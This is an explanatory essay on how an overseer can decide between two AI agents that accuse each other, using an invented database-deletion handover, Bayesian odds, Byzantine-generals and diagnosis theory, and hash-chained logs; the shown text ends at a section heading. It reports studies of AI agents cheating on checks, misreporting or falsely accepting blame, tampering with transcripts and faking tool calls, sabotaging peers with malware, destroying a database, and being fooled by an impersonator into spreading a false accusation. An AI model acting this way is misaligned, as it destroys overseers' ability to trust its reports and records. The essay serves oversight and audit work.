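# Deciding between two AI agents that accuse each other when one is lying

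## When two AI agents blame each other

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands, editing files or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. Companies increasingly put several agents on one job, passing work between them. When the job goes wrong, an obvious first step is to ask the agents what happened, and sometimes each blames the other. Deciding between their accounts is a problem of evidence, one that courts, auditors and police interviewers have long faced with people. But an AI agent may have lost part of its own history by the time anyone asks, and it may run on the same model as the agent it accuses.

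The handover case is an invented example. Two agents, Builder and Deployer, run on the same model and look after a company's database overnight. At 02:10 Builder passes Deployer a database script with a short message. At 02:14 a table disappears from the database. When the company asks about it in the morning, Builder says it wrote "test run only", but Deployer says Builder wrote "run".

The company is the overseer, the person or organisation responsible for the agents and for what happens after the dispute. The judge decides which account is true and may be a member of staff or another AI model. Builder and Deployer are in a mutual accusation, meaning each says that the other did the disputed act or is giving a false account of it. The honest side is the agent whose account of the disputed fact is true, whatever its motives, so an agent that gets the facts wrong in good faith is not the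 honest side.

The damage in the example is realistic. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July 2026 that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups saved only part of the data. The Russian headline gives the agent's own report: "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." Only one agent was involved and it confessed, so nobody had to choose between conflicting accounts.

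### What counts as lying

A judge cannot look up what an agent intended. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Agents of Chaos* when describing a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents that had email accounts and chat access. They therefore used words such as "believed" or "refused" to refer only to observable behaviour and to what the agents reported about themselves.

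Lying needs a similar convention. A model works from its context, the text it can read at a given moment, so the judge can compare an agent's account with what happened and with what was in the agent's context when it gave the account. On this reading, an agent lies if its account is false and its context showed this. If the account is false but consistent with everything still in its context, the agent is sincerely wrong.

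This definition can count an honest mistake as a lie, because models sometimes misread text that is in plain view. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and a plan there to give the false account would show that it was deliberate, but a judge can't count on finding one.

### Explanations other than one liar

Suppose Builder did write "test run only". Deployer's account is then false, but Deployer may still be sincere, because the instruction may have dropped out of its context. When an agent on a long job fills up its context, the software that runs it has the model summarise its history, then deletes the history and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what these summaries leave out. In one set of tasks that opened with three rules against cheating, the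 first summary had lost about one rule on average, and about two were gone by the tenth. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

The instruction "test run only" is easily lost. Deployer can reread the script on disk, but the restriction on its use may exist only in the message. A summary that records "received script from Builder, to be run" omits that restriction, which turns one agent's account into the other's.

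Losing the original wording can change what an agent does as well as what it remembers. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents on seven models a standing rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and later asked them to break it. No agent did so while the rule was in its context. After their context was summarized once, the agents broke the rule in 30% of runs. The rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models, and the average would probably be lower with longer summaries, since Chen had set them to be very short. Losing the rule is fairly clearly the cause, because agents broke it in 38% of runs where the summary had dropped it and in none where the summary had kept it.

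In the handover case, the timing of the summary would therefore matter. If Deployer's history was summarized between 02:10 and 02:14, the loss of the phrase "test run only" could explain both the deletion and the false account. If it was summarized at 05:00, Deployer still had the phrase in view when the table was deleted, and the loss explains only the false account. The overseer would want to treat these situations differently, even though Deployer says the same thing in the morning in both.

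Builder, too, can be wrong without lying. It may have planned to write "test run only", sent a shorter message, and then reported the message it had planned as the one it sent. Shapira and colleagues saw several agents report a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted the report.

Agents also misplace blame without any memory loss. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested a chain of six agents, each handling one step of a supply process. The experiment planted a defect at a known step and let every agent file a report that could name a suspected origin. Nothing in the set-up rewarded deceit. In chains running on the model GPT-4.1 mini, no agent named the true origin in 59.5% of episodes, and the agents constantly pointed to the first step. An AI auditor that read only the reports then found the true origin in 4.1% of those episodes, less often than random guessing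 would have. When it read the raw documentation of the same episodes, it found the true origin in 60.3%.

Both accounts can be false. For example, the message may have said "test run first, then run", and each agent reported a different half. Neither side is then honest, so a judge who has to pick one will be wrong either way.

The remaining possibility is an outsider. Someone posing as Builder might have sent Deployer a further message at 02:12 that said "run". Builder would be right about what it sent and Deployer right about what it received. The accusation that each makes against the other would be false, and neither would have lied. (A fault in the messaging software that cut off the first word or two of the message could produce much the same picture with nobody to blame.)

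Shapira and colleagues showed that an impostor could fool an agent with just its owner's display name and a new private channel. One of their agents, Ash, refused orders from a researcher using the owner's display name because it could see in that channel that the account was not the owner's. When the researcher opened a new private channel, where Ash had none of the earlier history, Ash believed the researcher was its owner. In a later test, Natalie Shapira posed as the owner in the same way, told Ash that a certain man was planning to harm the owner and others, and asked it to warn everybody. Ash emailed its full contact list and other people, and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Within minutes, recipients were asking Shapira about the message.

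Ash spread a false and damaging charge against a person, not another agent, so the case only resembles a mutual accusation, but it is still useful to a judge. By the test above, Ash did not lie, since nothing in its context showed the charge to be false. The liar was a third party, whom a judge would miss by asking only which of the two was lying.

### Accusations between agents in practice

The clearest published example of one agent wrongly accusing another comes from a game in the AI Village, a project in which agents from several companies work together, each on its own computer, and talk in a shared group chat. AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) sets out the rules, which the agents received on 5 March 2026. The agents had to build a computer game together. Each morning every agent rolled a die in private, and any agent that rolled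 a 1 was a saboteur for the day and had to slip references to eggs into the computer game unnoticed. An agent that suspected another could call a meeting if three others agreed. The group then had five minutes to talk and vote, and a majority vote removed the suspect for the rest of the day.

In *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, Tekofsky describes how other AI agents came to suspect GPT-5 of sabotage. Technical problems kept GPT-5 quiet on the first day, and the other agents grew wary of it. By the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 was so convinced of GPT-5's guilt that it "found" the letters EGG in the white space of a script GPT-5 had written. The other agents went along, and the vote against GPT-5 was unanimous. GPT-5 apologised, although it had never been a saboteur.

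The agents knew from the rules to expect saboteurs, so we can't infer much from the episode about how often such things happen in ordinary work. But the truth came out at the end, so we can see how misleading the usual signs were. The accuser was confident and could cite something as evidence, the bystanders agreed with the accuser, and the accused acted guilty.

The bystanders probably agreed because models tend to believe an accuser they already trust, whichever side the accuser is really on. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify hidden wolves, and showed 1,224 suspicions and accusations to 40 models observing as villagers. The models rated the players on a scale from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf), then reported how much each message had changed their ratings. A direct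 accusation raised suspicion of the accused by an average of 0.98 points when the accuser was a villager and 0.74 points when the accuser was a wolf. Suspicion of the accuser fell in both cases. When the observer already trusted the accuser, suspicion of the accused rose by nearly the same amount whether the accuser was a villager (0.94 points) or a wolf (0.96 points). Larger models were better at resisting accusers they distrusted. The study covered only models with downloadable weights and up to 120 billion parameters, so it may overstate the problem for the strongest agents, though the village's vote was consistent with its results.

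GPT-5's apology is not very unusual either. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) let agents bring their work to a verifiably correct state, then blamed them for a fault they had no means of checking. Claude Sonnet 5 at least partly accepted the blame in 3.5% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 41.0%, and the small model Qwen-3.5-9B in 68.7%. How strongly an apology indicates fault therefore depends heavily on the model, and for some models it is very weak evidence.

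Agents can also suspect each other when none of them has done anything wrong. Anthropic gave three Claude agents the same back-end system to rewrite, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. According to TechRadar, each agent concluded that the others were deliberately trying to block it. In some runs, an agent noticed the conflict and asked for human help, but in others the agents sabotaged each other with self-replicating malware. Anthropic says the underlying weakness is that agents have difficulty treating other agents as distinct, long-lived peers with their own goals. An overseer who interviewed the three agents before the sabotage began would have heard three sincere but mistaken accusations.

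### Whether agents report a peer that cheats

The accusations so far have been false, but an overseer also needs to know how often an agent reports a colleague's real wrongdoing. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty measured this in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* in November 2026. They formed 420 teams, each with three agents and a fourth member that followed a script. Every agent got a short programming task with five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the instructions, so honest code could not pass them all. In a third of the teams, the scripted member posted in the team chat that it had written the expected answer into its code and that everyone does it. The researchers then checked whether each agent's final report to its user mentioned what the scripted member had done.

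| Model | Opened the peer's message | Cheated on its own task | Mentioned the peer's cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.8% | 0% | 90.0–96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 0% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.3% | 98.3% | 0–20% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.8% | 98.3% | 0–20% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 76.7% | 0–20% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.0% | 90.0% | 0–20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% | 0–20% |

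The last two columns cover the teams with the cheating peer, and the column on opened messages also includes teams whose scripted peer reported honest work. The 0–20% entries are a single range that Ozer and colleagues report for all five models. The higher figure for Opus comes from teams that knew a human auditor would review the chat. Across all models, 31.0% of agents mentioned the peer with an auditor and 29.0% without, which is not a reliable difference.

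GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the message because it submitted its work as soon as its tests passed, so its low reporting rate is not evidence that it was reluctant to report. The other four models mostly read the message, but they had mostly cheated too. The experiment does not show whether they kept quiet for that reason or because the message seemed unremarkable to them. Either way, a lack of complaints from a team of such agents would give an overseer little evidence that Deployer had done nothing wrong.

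The high Claude figures also need careful interpretation, because the experiment measured only willingness to report. The scripted peer had confessed in writing, so an agent just had to pass the confession on. The peer never denied anything or accused anyone in return, so the experiment did not test how well an agent can identify a culprit who contests the charge.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. In summer 2026, OpenAI agents shared exploits over a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the others. It suggests this is because an agent was unlikely to come across the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

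## What the accusations alone can show

Before anyone opens a log, the company has only the two agents' conflicting accounts of the message. A judge can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to work out how much these accounts should change their view of which agent is lying. When the two agents are alike, the accounts should not change it at all.

### Odds and the likelihood ratio

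Suppose for the moment that exactly one agent is lying. Write E for a piece of evidence and P(E | Deployer lies) for the probability of seeing it if Deployer is the liar. Bayes' rule is then

P(Deployer lies | E) = P(E | Deployer lies) × P(Deployer lies) ÷ P(E)

and the formula for Builder has the same shape. Dividing one by the other cancels P(E), which is usually the hardest term to estimate, and leaves

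odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds that Deployer is the liar are the probability that Deployer is lying divided by the probability that Builder is. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if Deployer is lying than if Builder is. Say the company starts at even odds, then learns that Deployer looked up the command for a test run at 02:11. It guesses that Deployer would do this 60% of the time after reading "test run only" and 10% of the time after reading "run". The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, which raises the odds from even to 6 to 1.

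If Deployer is lying, Builder truthfully says that Deployer's account is false, and Deployer says the same about Builder's to protect itself. If Builder is lying, the judge hears the same two accusations. The accusations are equally probable in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

This doesn't depend on agents always accusing each other. An agent's accusation ratio is the probability that it accuses its colleague when it is itself at fault, divided by the probability that it does so when it is not. The likelihood ratio for a mutual accusation is Deployer's accusation ratio divided by Builder's. Two agents on the same model, with similar instructions, should have about the same accusation ratio, so the likelihood ratio should again be about 1.

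If the two agents run on different models, their accusations can carry some information. Mao and colleagues measured how often models accept unfounded blame. At the rates they found, an innocent Qwen-3.5-9B agent would deny the accusation about 31% of the time and an innocent Claude Sonnet 5 agent about 97%. If both always deny when guilty, a mutual accusation gives odds of about 3 to 1 that Qwen is the guilty one, because an innocent Qwen would probably have accepted the blame. But if each model accepts blame as often when guilty as when innocent, the odds are even. Mao and colleagues tested only agents whose work was correct, so the company would have to measure how guilty agents behave.

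### The Byzantine generals

Computer scientists ran into the same deadlock with machines. A faulty component can send different values to different parts of a system, which then disagree about what it sent. Engineers generally assumed that three processors could cope if one of them was faulty, until *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that they could not. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the problem as a story about an army.

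A commander sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger, and any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order. If the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

A commander sends orders to two lieutenants, and one of the three may be a traitor. Lieutenant 1 is loyal and receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 2 may be lying, or the commander may have sent each of them a different order. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages either way, so he has to act the same way in both cases. He must attack, since the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who had received "retreat" would have to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat, and Lamport and colleagues showed that no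 procedure for three generals can prevent this.

In the handover case, Builder is the commander, Deployer is Lieutenant 2, and the company is Lieutenant 1. Builder tells the company the message was "test run only", and Deployer reports that it was "run". Either Deployer is misreporting what it received, or Builder sent Deployer one message and told the company it had sent another. Whether the company's policy is to believe the sender or the recipient, it would be right in one situation and wrong in the other.

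Adding recipients can ensure that the loyal parties agree on what to do without necessarily revealing who the traitor is. With unsigned messages, coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals, so four are enough for one traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, who tell each other what they received and each follow the majority. Suppose Builder had copied its message to the company and to another agent at 02:10, both copies read "test run only", and Deployer still reported "run". The company would know which instruction to treat as the agreed one, but not who lied, because Builder could have sent "run" to Deployer alone.

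Signatures remove the obstacle if, as Lamport and colleagues assumed, nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, any change to a signed message can be detected, and anyone can check the signature. Three generals are then enough. If the commander sends two different orders, the lieutenants compare them, find his signature on both and know that he is the traitor. If Builder had signed its messages, an honest Deployer could produce a signed "run" and a lying one could not. This only works if somebody has kept the message. An honest Deployer that lost its only copy when the software summarised its context would look just like a liar.

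The generals also have more reliable messaging than the company does. Even without signatures, their messages all arrive unaltered, the recipient always knows who sent them, and a missing message can be noticed. An impostor writing to Deployer at 02:12, or a fault that cut off the words "test" and "only", would break those assumptions, and then it is possible that neither agent lied.

### Agents that test each other

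An overseer might instead ask each agent to inspect the other's work. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966) worked out what can be learned when the parts of a computer test each other. In their model, each unit passes or fails some of the others. A sound unit is always right, but a faulty one may give any answer, so its results are unreliable.

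If Builder and Deployer accuse each other, then Builder, Deployer or both must be faulty, because two sound agents would have cleared each other. Suppose a third agent, Checker, inspects both, clears Builder and accuses Deployer. The table lists every possible set of faulty agents.

| Faulty agents | Builder and Deployer only | With Checker's two results |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ruled out | Ruled out |
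| Builder | Possible | Ruled out |
| Deployer | Possible | Possible |
| Builder and Deployer | Possible | Ruled out |
| Checker | – | Ruled out |
| Builder and Checker | – | Possible |
| Deployer and Checker | – | Possible |
| All three | – | Possible |

If the company can assume that only one agent is faulty, then it is Deployer. The company doesn't need to test Checker, because the mutual accusation already places the one fault with Builder or Deployer. If two agents may be faulty, Checker could be covering for Builder, so the accusations no longer show whether Builder or Deployer is lying.

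Preparata and colleagues proved that finding up to *t* faulty units takes at least 2*t* + 1 units. If 2*t* units split into two equal camps, and each unit passes its own camp and fails the other, the results could occur whichever camp is faulty, so they can't identify the faulty one. Two agents accusing each other are the smallest example, with one agent in each camp. Identifying up to two faulty agents would take at least five agents. The same minimum applies if the overseer only needs to be sure of finding one faulty unit, which it can replace before testing again.

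Having enough agents is not sufficient, because Preparata and colleagues also showed that at least *t* others must test each one. *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (Hakimi and Amin, 1974) proved that these two conditions suffice as long as no two units test each other, but Builder and Deployer do test each other. Suppose Builder also inspects Checker, and Checker inspects nobody. Each of the three agents has been inspected once, but the company is no closer to knowing whether Builder or Deployer is lying. Checker has to inspect the disputants to help settle the question.

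All of this assumes that sound units test correctly, and AI agents don't meet that assumption. Meta's HackBench tests how well models find cheating in the logs of AI research agents. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes 169 logs with a median length of over a million characters. The logs average 264 commands, and typically just one is the cheat. Models were scored from 0 to 100 on F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the cheating commands and raises few false alarms. Claude Opus 5 did best of eight models with 64.88. Six of the eight scored below 53, some because they flagged many normal commands and others because they missed much of the cheating. Stronger models have come out since, but these eight had no reason to protect anyone and could see the whole log.

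An honest agent that makes mistakes is still useful, though its findings no longer rule anything out. If Checker names the right agent 80% of the time, whichever agent that is, its finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. Several Checkers on the same model may share a blind spot, so the company can't treat each one's finding as independent evidence with a ratio of 4. The agents in Arslan's supply chains kept blaming the first step, so polling more of them would just have repeated the error.

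The theory also needs a limit on how many units are faulty, and inspecting a teammate's work can push the number past that limit by making more agents faulty. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six models. The agents could cheat to pass an automatic check, which is called reward hacking. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A Checker that has worked alongside Builder and Deployer is therefore a less reliable witness than one that joins after the event, and it may be too optimistic to assume that only one agent in a team is faulty.

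### Track records as starting odds

If the accusations leave the odds unchanged, a judge with no other evidence has only the starting odds, and the natural place to look for those is each agent's record. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of test runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

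Suppose an Astra agent and a Grok agent accuse each other of cheating, and the overseer knows that exactly one of them did it. If the published rates apply and the agents act independently, the two possibilities have these probabilities:

- Grok cheated and Astra did not: 0.509 × 0.992 ≈ 0.5049
- Astra cheated and Grok did not: 0.008 × 0.491 ≈ 0.0039

The odds are about 129 to 1 that Grok is the cheat. That is twice the ratio of the two agents' cheating rates, which is about 64 to 1, because Astra can be the sole cheat only when Grok behaves, and Grok behaves about half the time.

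Odds like 129 to 1 are less conclusive than they look because they depend mostly on the smaller rate, and small rates are hard to measure. Faisal reports a measured rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. If Opus took Astra's place, the odds against Grok would be about 24 to 1 at the measured rate, 85 to 1 at the bottom of the interval and 12 to 1 at the top.

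A more serious problem is that the cheating rates depend on the tests. Gray Swan selected its scenarios, which it calls ordinary tasks, to show whether an agent will take a shortcut. In one, the agent had to free space in a shared store of build files, and it deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. A job that offers no such shortcut will produce less cheating, and perhaps a different ranking. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Simple changes that closed off loopholes cut cheating by 87.7%.

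Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises, and cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt forbade it most strongly, though four models cheated more under such prompts. Vaid's teams show that other agents' behavior matters as well, so a 0.8% rate measured on an agent working alone is weak evidence of how the same agent will behave after it has seen another agent misbehave without consequences.

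A model's cheating rate also doesn't show how often it lies. Britain's AI Security Institute caught all five models it examined taking banned shortcuts in cybersecurity tests. When testers asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). The models may have been hiding the cheating, or may not have counted what they did as cheating. Either way, the overseer in the handover case needs to know how often an agent misreports a message, and nobody has published that rate for either model in the Astra and Grok example.

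Using such odds to close a case also creates a problem. If the overseer always rules for the agent with the better record, Grok will lose every dispute with Astra, including those in which Astra cheated. The overall error rate might be under 1%, but Grok would lose 100% of the cases in which it was honest. An Astra agent that knew of the policy could blame Grok for anything. The record is a reasonable starting point and a reason to check Grok's work first, but evidence about the particular act has to come from elsewhere.

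Builder and Deployer run on the same model, so the published rate applies equally to both and the starting odds are even. The company's own history with the two agents in these roles would be a better guide. If Deployer has run twenty scripts without authority and Builder has never misreported a message, that is much more relevant to the case than any benchmark.

### How AI observers react to an accusation

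A judge that followed Bayes' rule would start from the record and not change its view because of the mutual accusation. AI models don't do this reliably. In the Werewolf study by Yang and colleagues, accusations shifted suspicion from the accuser to the accused. Even voicing a suspicion lowered trust in the suspected player, by 0.49 points on the −3 to +3 scale if the speaker was a villager and by 0.30 if it was a wolf. These drops were at most half as large as those from a direct accusation.

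Some of this is sensible, because five of the seven players are villagers, so an accusation from an unknown player is probably sincere. One villager also has a role that lets it learn who the wolves are. The models had some idea of whom to trust, since they rated wolves as more suspicious than villagers before any accusation. Problems arise when they trust the wrong player. Yang and colleagues also ran a small follow-up on six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table compares them with the average for the open-weight models (models anyone can download) in the main study.

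| Accuser | Suspicion of accused, open-weight | Suspicion of accused, closed | Suspicion of accuser, open-weight | Suspicion of accuser, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted villager | +0.94 | +0.63 | −0.51 | −0.39 |
| Trusted wolf | +0.96 | +0.81 | −0.52 | −0.55 |
| Distrusted villager | +0.33 | −0.46 | −0.56 | +1.14 |
| Distrusted wolf | +0.14 | −0.62 | −0.14 | +0.87 |

The closed models were better overall at turning against wolves who accused others. After a wolf's direct accusation, their suspicion of the accused fell by 0.13 points and their suspicion of the wolf rose by 0.50. But they still followed wolves they trusted, if anything more than they followed trusted villagers. When a villager they distrusted made an accusation, their suspicion of that villager rose by 1.14 points. So an honest agent with a poor reputation can come under more suspicion by accusing the real culprit.

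The study did not test how an observer judges mutual accusations, because the models reacted to one message at a time and the researchers did not measure the effect of a reply. Judging by the figures, speaking first seems to be an advantage, because the first accusation makes the observer more suspicious of the accused, who then has to reply while less trusted. With the closed models, an honest reply might even count against the accused. This is an inference from the table, and nobody has tested it yet.

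There are other reasons for caution. The 40 entries in the main study cover only 29 models, because eleven were run both with and without written-out reasoning. The researchers reminded each model of its earlier rating before asking how much the message had changed that rating, which may have anchored the answer. Werewolf players also expect lies and have little evidence except talk, whereas a judge at the company could ask for the message itself.

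An overseer who wants to use an AI judge can easily check it for this weakness by asking for its odds before and after it reads the two accusations, trying both speaking orders. Builder and Deployer run on the same model and have made the same kind of accusation against each other, so if the odds move, the judge is responding to something other than evidence.

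## Securing records that neither agent can alter

The accusations leave the company at even odds, so it has to decide the case from records, and several probably exist. Each agent runs inside a harness, the software that calls tools on the model's behalf and usually writes a history of the run. The messaging software may hold a copy of what Builder sent, the database may have logged the deletion, and the firm that supplies the model may have stored every request. These records won't all last, because services delete old logs on a schedule, a harness may summarise an agent's history again, and an agent that can write to its own history can edit it.

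Before it questions either agent, the company should therefore suspend both, remove their write access and copy every record of the night to a place neither can reach. Then it should ask who wrote each record and who could have changed it since. Zhao argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) that a record's trustworthiness depends on both. The answers establish provenance, meaning evidence of who produced a message, file or action, and from what. If the only copy of the message is in a file that Deployer can edit, it is little better as evidence than Deployer's own claim.

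Agents sometimes tamper with records. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), investigators found that at least 20% of the agents showed interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls.

### Making changes visible

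A hash function turns a text of any length into a fixed-length number that serves as the text's fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even a small edit gives a different one. In a hash chain, the log-keeper computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so every fingerprint depends on the whole log up to that point.

In a toy version, each letter has a value from a = 1 to z = 26, and an entry's letter total is the sum of those values. The entry's fingerprint is the last three digits of (7 × the previous fingerprint) + the letter total, with 0 as the previous fingerprint for the first entry. The last column shows the fingerprints after someone has changed "test run only" to "run".

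| Time | Entry | Letter total | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | test run only | 183 | 183 | 53 |
| 02:12 | script started | 172 | 453 | 543 |
| 02:14 | table deleted | 95 | 266 | 896 |

If a forger changes the first entry but leaves the old fingerprints in place, anyone who repeats the calculation will get 53 where the log has 183. A more careful forger recomputes all three fingerprints. The chain is then consistent, but its last fingerprint is 896 instead of 266, and only someone who had recorded the 266 beforehand could detect the change.

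The toy function is easy to fool, since "run only test" also adds up to 183. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two texts with the same fingerprint. They also cover more than the text. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, used

h_k = H(h_{k−1} ‖ s_k ‖ t_k ‖ H(c_k))

where H is the hash function, h_k the fingerprint of entry k, s_k its number, t_k its type (such as "sent" or "received") and c_k its content. The sign ‖ means joining the pieces end to end.

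A digital signature ties a text to whoever holds a particular key. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives everyone a public key. Its software computes the signature, a number, from the message and the private key, and anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature on "test run only" means that somebody with Builder's private key signed those exact words. It doesn't prove that the statement is true, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that it also doesn't prove that anyone intended what followed.

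It therefore matters who holds the key. If both agents' private keys are in files on a machine they share, Deployer can sign as Builder. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes a design in which a protected kernel holds each agent's key and signs for it, so the agent never has access to the key. Other systems save time by having the sender share a secret key with the gateway that receives its messages. *aiAuthZ* (2026) takes this approach and acknowledges that the resulting tag can't convince an outsider who distrusts the gateway, because the gateway could have produced it.

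Somebody also has to check the signatures. The agents in the Hugging Face incident shared a message board, and on 13 July one accidentally posted under another's name. The agents responded by adopting signatures, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). Nineteen of them published public keys and sent 429 signed messages that day. Investigators found that one agent had acted on a signature without checking it.

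A Merkle tree lets the company prove that one entry belongs to a log without handing over the rest. For a log with four entries, the log-keeper hashes each entry to get a fingerprint, hashes the first two fingerprints together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results into a single number, the root. To show that the first entry belongs, the company supplies that entry, the fingerprint of the second, and the combined fingerprint of the third and fourth. Anyone can recompute the root from these, and any change to the entry would give a different root. The proof needs two fingerprints for four entries, ten for about a thousand and twenty for about a million.

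The last fingerprint in a chain, or the root of a tree, represents the entire log. The log-keeper can create a checkpoint by depositing that value with an outside party. If the company had sent the fingerprint 266 to an independent timestamping service at 02:15, nobody could later pass off the chain ending in 896 as the original. But a checkpoint protects only the entries before it. With checkpoints on the hour, anyone who controlled the log would have had 46 minutes after the deletion to rewrite the record of the handover.

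| Tampering | Hash chain alone | Chain signed by its keeper | Signed chain with an outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits, deletes or reorders entries but leaves the old fingerprints | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| An intruder without the key edits entries and recomputes the chain | Missed | Exposed | Exposed |
| The keeper rewrites the log and signs it again | Missed | Missed | Exposed for entries before the checkpoint |
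| Someone cuts off the latest entries | Missed | Missed | Exposed for entries before the checkpoint |
| The keeper shows two people different logs | Keeper can disown one copy | Exposed if they compare copies | Exposed if both use the same checkpoint |
| The keeper omits an event or enters a false one at the time | Missed | Missed | Missed |

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) combined a hash chain and Merkle trees with checkpoints on a public blockchain. On simulated agent workloads, the full system caught every edit, deletion, reordering and split history they tried, with no false alarms. The checkpoints cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. A blockchain is useful mainly when two organisations can't agree on whom to trust. For an internal dispute like the handover case, Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is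 enough.

A log can also lose its last entries without tampering, if the harness lets an agent continue before an entry has reached the disk and the machine then crashes. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured the delay from waiting for the disk. In one test, waiting raised the median time per record from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds, which is very little for an agent that spends seconds on each step.

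### Intact but incomplete

The last row of the table matters most in a dispute. Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries since the log-keeper wrote them, and completeness means that the log contains every relevant event. Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints protect integrity, but Zhao proves that they can't establish completeness.

Suppose Builder's signed log contains two messages to Deployer. Builder may have sent only those two, or it may have sent a third, "run", and left it out. The log, its signatures and its checkpoints would be identical either way. Any rule based only on this log must therefore give the same result in both cases, and the only result that avoids error is "undecided". Lieutenant 1 faced the same problem in the story of the Byzantine generals.

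Zhao therefore allows three verdicts on a claim that every action of some kind followed a stated policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish a single violation. It is supported only if the records cover every such action and each one conforms. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. The policy, the period, the records, their writers and the rule for deciding must be fixed before anyone looks at the evidence.

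In an invented example, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make this claim checkable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments sent in March 2026. Each of these emails needs a permission that a person approved beforehand for that recipient and attachment. Three systems keep records: the agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

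For one email, the server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and the attachment's fingerprint match in all three records, so this email followed the policy. For another, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the server's complete log contains no permission. That one email contradicts the claim about March. (The click shows only that the interface registered a confirmation under the user's account.)

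The auditor can't decide the remaining two emails. For one, the agent's log lacks the field that would link the email to a permission, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A permission may have existed, so the auditor can't report a violation. For the other, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

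Builder's defence can take the same form, a claim that no message from Builder before 02:14 told Deployer to run the script for real. One genuine message giving that instruction would contradict the claim, but supporting it would take a record of every message Builder sent to Deployer. The company needs to be stricter than Zhao in one respect, because the proofs assume that the audited party may leave actions out but never invents them. A lying Deployer might well have entered a false "run" in its own log.

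### A second record outside the harness

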